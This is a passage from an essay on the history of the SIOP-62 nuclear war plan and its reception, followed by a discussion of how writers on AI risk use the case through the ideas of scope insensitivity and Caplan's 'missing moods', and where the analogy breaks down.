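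Kaplan had told much of this story before in *The Wizards of Armageddon*. A forum user, MKSheppard, has copied out parts of that book in *Wizards of Armageddon by Fred Kaplan*. The earlier book puts the briefings in mid-December, which cannot be right if the approval came on 2 December. It also describes the other chiefs' reactions. General Thomas White of the Air Force thought the plan splendid (Kaplan's word, not a quotation). General George Decker of the Army and Admiral Arleigh Burke of the Navy privately thought it excessive, but knew they would lose and gave general approval.

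Rubel was much more shaken. In his memoir, which Ellsberg quotes in *The Doomsday Machine*, he compares the briefing to the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where Nazi officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. The comparison, which he published decades later, is evidence of how one participant came to see the meeting and of how ordinary it must have seemed at the time.

McNamara was briefed in Omaha on 3 February 1961, two weeks after Kennedy took office. The plan had to destroy a large Soviet air-defence radar in Albania, even though Albania had already broken with Soviet policy. In *The Wizards of Armageddon*, Power smiles and tells McNamara he hopes nobody close to McNamara lives in Albania, since the plan will have to "wipe it out". McNamara glares at him. Weapons and Warfare attributes the same remark to White, so the speaker is uncertain, although it sounds like Power. When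 the RAND analyst William Kaufmann suggested sparing Soviet cities at first, Power shouted, "Why are you so concerned with saving their lives?" He added that if two Americans and one Russian were left at the end, the United States would have won.

The word "blindness" does not fit most of these people. Power and Shoup both knew that the attack would kill enormous numbers of people; Power did not mind, but Shoup objected. Burke and Decker had doubts but went along. Eisenhower approved the plan weeks before leaving office and reportedly said later that it frightened the devil out of him, according to the National Security Archive. McNamara called the fallout "fantastic". Kennedy said to Dean Rusk, his Secretary of State, "And we call ourselves the human race", possibly after the July 1961 briefing on nuclear war.

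These objections achieved so little partly because the critics wanted different things. Shoup wanted to leave out China, while Kistiakowsky asked why the later waves had to attack at all when the alert force would already do such extensive damage. Burke thought 640 Polaris missiles on submarines would be enough to deter the Soviet Union, but he would have aimed them at cities. They would also have given the Navy a large share of the nuclear budget. His staff objected more to waste than to killing civilians. SAC, meanwhile, had a finished plan, and it had more planning experience and more computers for the work than any other command.

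### The case for a terrible plan

The plan's defenders could say that its purpose was to frighten the Soviets out of attacking, so that nobody would ever carry it out. In the early 1960s, the Joint Chiefs worried that the threat was losing force. According to the Office of Joint History (2011), they thought an apparent loss of American credibility was making communist leaders bolder.

There is also a case for high assurance. When Power's staff finally studied losses to a Soviet attack in late 1961, they found that such losses would keep more American weapons from taking off than any other cause. Assigning four weapons to one target looks absurd if all four will arrive, but much less so if a Soviet first strike could destroy some of them. *To Kill Nations*, a history by Edward Kaplan, argues that the strategy was rational for people with little warning time, exposed bases and poor intelligence,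 whose best hope was to disarm the enemy in one rapid strike.

I would not dismiss this, but it proves less than the defenders need.

Deterrence depends on what the other side believes, and Soviet leaders never saw the assurance figures, so a 97 percent requirement could not have frightened them more than an 80 percent one. Kaufmann had also argued that the threat was hard to believe, because carrying it out over West Germany would lead to Soviet bombing of American cities. Fear of an American attack could also undermine deterrence. Burr reports that former Soviet officials told interviewers they had constantly expected an American first strike in a crisis and so thought they needed a preemptive option of their own. The absence of a nuclear war is consistent with the defenders' case, but it cannot show that a smaller plan, or one without China, would have failed.

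### What changed

Kennedy's officials knew the numbers, disliked the plan and had the authority to replace it. In April 1961 Ellsberg drafted new guidance, which McNamara sent to the Joint Chiefs in May. The guidance stated that the United States did not hold all the people of Russia, China or Eastern Europe responsible for their governments and did not aim to "maximize the number of people killed". It called for attacks that avoided major cities and for forces to be held in reserve.

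The commanders replied that they favoured more flexibility but could not yet provide it. They said they could not avoid hitting cities until their forces were better able to survive an attack. Power told the Joint Chiefs more than once that the old guidance was adequate for the next plan.

The Joint Chiefs issued new guidance anyway, in October 1961. SIOP-63, which took effect on 1 August 1962, divided the attack into three tasks: striking nuclear forces, other military forces outside major cities, and targets in cities. A president could order the first alone, the first two, or all three, and could withhold attacks on China or any satellite country. The guidance for SIOP-62 had not mentioned withholding attacks. By Strategic Air Command's count, the new plan offered as many as 4,000 courses of action.

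The later plan still committed forces with 3,419 weapons in August 1962, almost exactly as many as Kaysen had counted in SIOP-62, and the planners expected 3,711 by December. They set aside enough weapons to do "significant damage" to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. Their guidance was to favour the option that attacked everything when options competed for forces. Predicted fallout still exceeded the Joint Chiefs' limits in some places, even after the planners had reduced the size of bombs and raised the height of explosions. The Joint Chiefs approved the plan, told the staff to keep trying to meet the limits, and arranged a review of those limits.

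Some also doubted that anyone could use the new choices. A selective attack needed working communications between the president and his forces, and a Soviet strike would probably have destroyed those communications. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, Power's former deputy on the planning staff, preferred to trust each commander to do his best with what he had.

SIOP-63 shaped American plans until the mid-1970s. According to Burr, Richard Nixon was the first president to ask the Pentagon directly for limited nuclear options. In early 1974, the National Security Archive reports, he signed a directive calling for a "wide range" of them, but they did not become available until the late 1970s and early 1980s. Even then, a "limited" option could involve hundreds of weapons. According to Radice's summary in *NTI Seminar*, Fred Kaplan told a seminar that American nuclear policy had always had two levels,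 with sophisticated arguments about doctrine at the top and the exact opposite going on below.

Knowing the death toll was therefore not enough to change the plan, even for officials who could give orders. They also needed alternatives the military could carry out, and the persistence to see them through years of detailed planning. Butler says he cut the target list by 75 percent after reading it. He had unusual advantages, since he commanded the forces himself and the Cold War was ending. Because of secrecy, outsiders still could not tell in 2004 whether his cuts had lasted.

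## How writers on AI risk use the case: scope insensitivity, missing moods and rigid plans

In September 2023 a specialist in AI governance posted reading notes on Richard Rhodes's histories of the nuclear arms race. In a note on SIOP-62, the specialist suggests that people who plan for mass death as a job find it hard to avoid scope insensitivity and missing moods. Scope insensitivity means valuing a harm nearly the same when the number of victims differs greatly. A missing mood is the absence of the regret or alarm one would expect from someone who grasped the harm their position involves. The specialist illustrates both with a Wikipedia passage that gives a figure of 285 million deaths and in which General White calls the plan "splendid". The note does not include the estimate of 600 million.

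The item is only a few sentences long and makes no argument about AI. Citing Rhodes, it says the estimate counted only deaths from blast, whereas Ellsberg says it included deaths from fallout. Still, the two ideas are useful for thinking about SIOP-62 if they are kept separate.

### Did the planners undervalue large numbers?

The standard example of scope insensitivity is a 1992 study by William Desvousges and colleagues. They asked people how much their households would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. They told one group that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in deaths raised the offer by a tenth. A common explanation is that people picture one bird soaked in oil and put a price on that image.

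The economist Michael Hanemann objected in 1994 that the questionnaire had also described the losses as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the birds. Respondents could reasonably have thought that all three were small. Desvousges and two co-authors argued in 2012 that detecting some response to scale in a survey is not enough, because the response may still be far too small to make sense. Researchers still dispute how much of the effect is real indifference to numbers and how much comes from the way survey questions are asked.

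The bird study is a poor model of how SIOP-62 was planned in Omaha. Its participants considered the deaths and gave them a value that barely rose with the number of birds, whereas the planning process had no step for valuing enemy deaths. If twice as many people had lived around the same targets, the planners' rules for aim points and assurance would have produced the same plan. The limits on fallout were an exception, but they did not cover people in the Soviet Union and China. Even a planner who cared about every life equally could have followed these rules and produced SIOP-62.

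The remedy for scope insensitivity is to make large numbers easier to feel, for example with a film or a comparison to a known atrocity, but if the rules leave out deaths, someone has to change the rules. The history mostly supports the view that the rules were the problem, since years of official estimates of deaths changed the plans less than the new guidance of 1961 did.

Some of the individuals do look insensitive to scope. Power measured victory as two surviving Americans for every surviving Russian, and by that measure a war with a million dead and a war with a billion dead could be equally good results.

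But ignoring the number is not always a mistake. Shoup's objection to bombing China would have been just as good if the plan had struck one Chinese city. Ellsberg seems to have reached a similar view of his own work. In *Facing AI Doom, Lessons from Daniel Ellsberg (Pentagon Papers)*, Shapira interviews Ellsberg's son Michael, who helped edit his father's books. According to Michael, his father's revised plan would have killed about 100 million people by the planners' own calculations, and his father later considered taking any part in the process the most shameful thing he had ever done. If the figures are right, the revision would have saved 500 million lives in a war, which someone who cared only about scope would call an enormous achievement.

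### Missing moods

The economist Bryan Caplan introduced the second idea. Caplan (2016), in *The Missing Moods*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Some policies have terrible costs even when they are justified. Modern wars, for example, nearly always kill many innocent people.
2. A reasonable supporter who had weighed those costs would regret them. A reasonable hawk would be sorrowful and would keep looking for a peaceful way out.
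3. Most actual supporters show some other mood. The hawks Caplan knows tend towards anger and machismo, and some laugh when he raises civilian deaths.
4. These supporters have therefore probably not weighed the costs, and their opinions deserve less trust.

Caplan treats a missing mood as a strong reason to think a view is false, but not as proof. He also applies the test to his fellow pacifists, admitting that many of them sympathise with the evil regimes they do not want to fight.

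Power fits the description of the hawk almost perfectly, especially if he did joke about wiping out Albania. Caplan also complains that hawks excuse civilian deaths by appealing to the enemy's collective guilt, an idea that Ellsberg's 1961 draft guidance had rejected.

When the essay first appeared on Econlib, an economics site, one objection from readers was that hawks may hide their sympathy because an enemy who expects sympathy can exploit it. This is a good point about nuclear deterrence, since a SAC commander who openly grieved for Soviet civilians might have made the American threat less believable. But Power made his remarks to American officials and analysts in closed briefings, with no Soviet audience.

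Another reader argued that nobody supports a policy whose harms look terrible to them. On this view, a supporter is calm because they disagree with Caplan about the facts. The reader added that opponents of open borders could equally ask why Caplan, who favours open borders, is not frightened that they will bring down Western civilisation.

This objection is strong in general but weak against the Joint Chiefs, who had supplied the estimated death toll themselves. They could accept that figure and still be calm if they thought the order would never come, the alternative was worse, or enemy lives mattered little.

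#### Researchers who seem calm

Luke Muehlhauser, a grant-maker in AI governance, applied Caplan's idea to AI in *Musk’s non-missing mood* (2021). He describes conversations with machine learning researchers who put the chance that AI will destroy civilisation within a few decades at 5, 15 or even 40 percent. Many did not seem upset or appear to be doing anything about it.

Muehlhauser's inference differs from Caplan's. Caplan's hawk sincerely supports the war but has not considered how much harm it would do, whereas Muehlhauser wonders whether the researchers believe their own numbers. The post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* makes a related complaint, that the concern researchers show in public is "wildly out of step" with the claim that half of them see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from their work. A commenter replied that this treats cautious people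 as if they had accepted a frightening picture of the world and then acted badly on it, when they may never have accepted it.

Surveys give the commenter some support. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents to one large poll put the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 5 percent or more. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's point of view. In another survey, University College London researchers questioned more than 4,000 people. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says the results suggest that they mostly are not. If researchers think the risk is negligible, their calm does not need explaining.

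People may state a high probability of doom without feeling it. *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood*, written by an optimist about AI, accepts a 25 percent chance of doom for the sake of discussion, because other people may be right. But the author's own intuition puts the chance much lower, and the author's feelings follow that intuition. The author also admits to being unusually detached, and would probably stay calm if an unstoppable asteroid were on its way. Someone like this is sincere and has considered the risk, but would still fail Muehlhauser's test.

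Muehlhauser's counterexample was Elon Musk, who looked dejected when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had warned President Obama, Congress and the state governors about AI and that nobody had listened. Muehlhauser believed that Musk felt the danger viscerally. Michael Ellsberg asks why, in that case, Musk is racing to build the technology himself. Musk's sadness was a poor guide to what he would do, though it may have been good evidence of what he believed at the time. By August 2026 his public mood was also quite different. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, reports Musk predicting an age of "amazing abundance" while putting the chance that killer robots murder everyone at 10 to 20 percent.

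Alarm is also much easier to find than in 2021. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, describes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling for AI companies to slow down, and nearly everyone suddenly agreeing. Critics do not take this alarm as a sign of reliability. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story the industry itself has imposed.

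If people read calm as disbelief and alarm as marketing, moods are weak evidence about AI. Sacrifices, such as giving up a salary or a lead over a competitor, are more informative.

#### Eisenhower

Eisenhower, whom SIOP-62 reportedly frightened, had the mood that Caplan asks for. He approved the plan anyway.

Caplan's test is about whose judgement to trust, so this does not refute him. By that standard Eisenhower does better than Power, and he had at least asked for a study of the alternatives. But his case is strong evidence against the hope that leaders will stop a plan because it horrifies them. His regret was sincere, but he still believed that a limited nuclear war would not stay limited, and he had no finished alternative in front of him.

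### What AI writers take from Ellsberg

Writers on AI seldom discuss the rigidity of SIOP-62, and then only briefly. Shapira's interview comes closest. He describes planners spending years on flight paths that would let American bombers escape each other's explosions, in a plan that would have killed hundreds of millions of people, and calls this "a major missing mood". Michael Ellsberg mentions the single plan for Russia and China, and concludes that people can work inside a system that seems rational by its own bureaucratic logic but is insane.

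His retelling merges the Joint Chiefs' graph with their later table. He remembers his father describing a graph that began at about 300 million deaths and rose to 600 million over several months.

Michael Ellsberg and Shapira argue mainly that if an AI company's internal estimates show much more danger than its leaders admit, its employees owe the public a warning, even if it costs them a fortune. Michael Ellsberg also takes his father's question about how many people had a finger on the nuclear button and applies it to the proposal to give everyone a personal superintelligence, an AI more capable than any human. He says that one or two percent of people are sociopaths, and that any such plan therefore has to explain what happens when they use theirs.

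These are Michael's own conclusions. He says his father, Daniel Ellsberg, who died in 2023, was agnostic about AI and said it was not his field. Michael showed him an early GPT model, but Daniel was not very impressed. Michael, who puts the chance of doom at 99 percent, thinks he could persuade his father if Daniel were alive today.

Online reviewers of *The Doomsday Machine* who worry about global catastrophes have mostly written about institutions. They trace the plan to bomb China to ordinary incentives, such as each military service's wish for a larger budget and a part in the war. One notes that in the book Ellsberg repeatedly warns officials of a possible disaster, they agree that it could happen, and nothing changes. These reviewers mention AI only in passing or not at all. In *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines*, an interview for the careers organisation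 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris (2018) likewise present the problem as one of "institutional insanity".

The fullest comparison between Ellsberg's colleagues and AI researchers, an essay from 2022, is about the missile gap rather than the war plan. In the late 1950s, RAND analysts believed that the Soviet Union was about to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Ellsberg and a colleague did not join the pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect. In 1961, American intelligence found that the Soviets had four such missiles, compared with about forty American ones. The essay describes the same urgency and sense of mission among people working on AI, and argues that they should make sure a rival is racing before they join a race.

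Other writers use different nuclear comparisons. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* lists the usual ones as the Manhattan Project, the short American monopoly on the bomb, and deterrence theory, and asks how well they fit superintelligence. In December 2026, Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* also used the Manhattan Project to argue that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a moral and political responsibility. Garton Ash's title refers to Hiroshima. SIOP-62 is less famous but, unlike these cases, it shows a large organisation routinely preparing a catastrophe whose death toll it had already estimated.

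### How far the comparison goes

The closest parallel is competition. SAC and the Navy competed for weapons and money while both prepared for war with the Soviet Union. AI companies compete with one another while their governments worry about China, and Michael Ellsberg says people at both levels make the same excuse, that someone else will build it if they don't. He also points out that McNamara could order a new war plan without anyone else's agreement, whereas an AI company that withdrew would leave the others racing.

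AI development also divides labour in a similar way. Like the officers who each planned one part of the attack, an engineer can make one part of a model faster without having an opinion on whether anyone should build the model. But unlike the officers, the engineer can read and argue about the risks in public.

The comparison on secrecy is weaker than the interview suggests. The 1961 estimate was secret and the officials who saw it did not seriously dispute it, whereas estimates of the danger from AI are public and people dispute them constantly. Michael Ellsberg's rule for insiders depends on companies having private estimates that are much worse than what their leaders say. That is possible, but he states it as a condition and does not describe any such estimate.

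The plan's rigidity has even less of a parallel in AI development, which has no single timetable written in advance and carried out on one order. Companies often change direction, and competition and money make it hard for them to stop. SIOP-62 would be a better warning for a military that let AI systems launch a prearranged response, because people would then have made the decision before they knew the circumstances, as the planners did with China.

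The largest difference between SIOP-62 and an AI catastrophe is intent. Under SIOP-62, hundreds of millions of people would have died because a president gave an order and the armed services carried it out correctly. Most people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it to be unintended, the result of a system that its makers failed to control. The makers would die too, so an AI researcher cannot stay calm by telling himself that the victims are the enemy, as an officer in Omaha could. He may have a better reason to be calm, however, if he does not expect the catastrophe to happen.

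So the argument depends on the probability of extinction. For a researcher who really believed that probability was 5 percent, the expected toll among eight billion people would be 400 million deaths, which is comparable to the toll Ellsberg reported. But the Joint Chiefs' figure was an estimate of how many people would die if war broke out, and their staff could calculate it from population data and the measured effects of nuclear tests. Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe this way, and the survey answers are personal judgements about something that has never happened.

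AI also has benefits that people already enjoy, as Michael Ellsberg acknowledges, while a war plan's only benefit is that it may never be used. A developer can believe the danger is real and still think the gains are worth it. Caplan would expect that developer to be unhappy about the risk, but no one could tell from the unhappiness whether the developer had judged the risk correctly.
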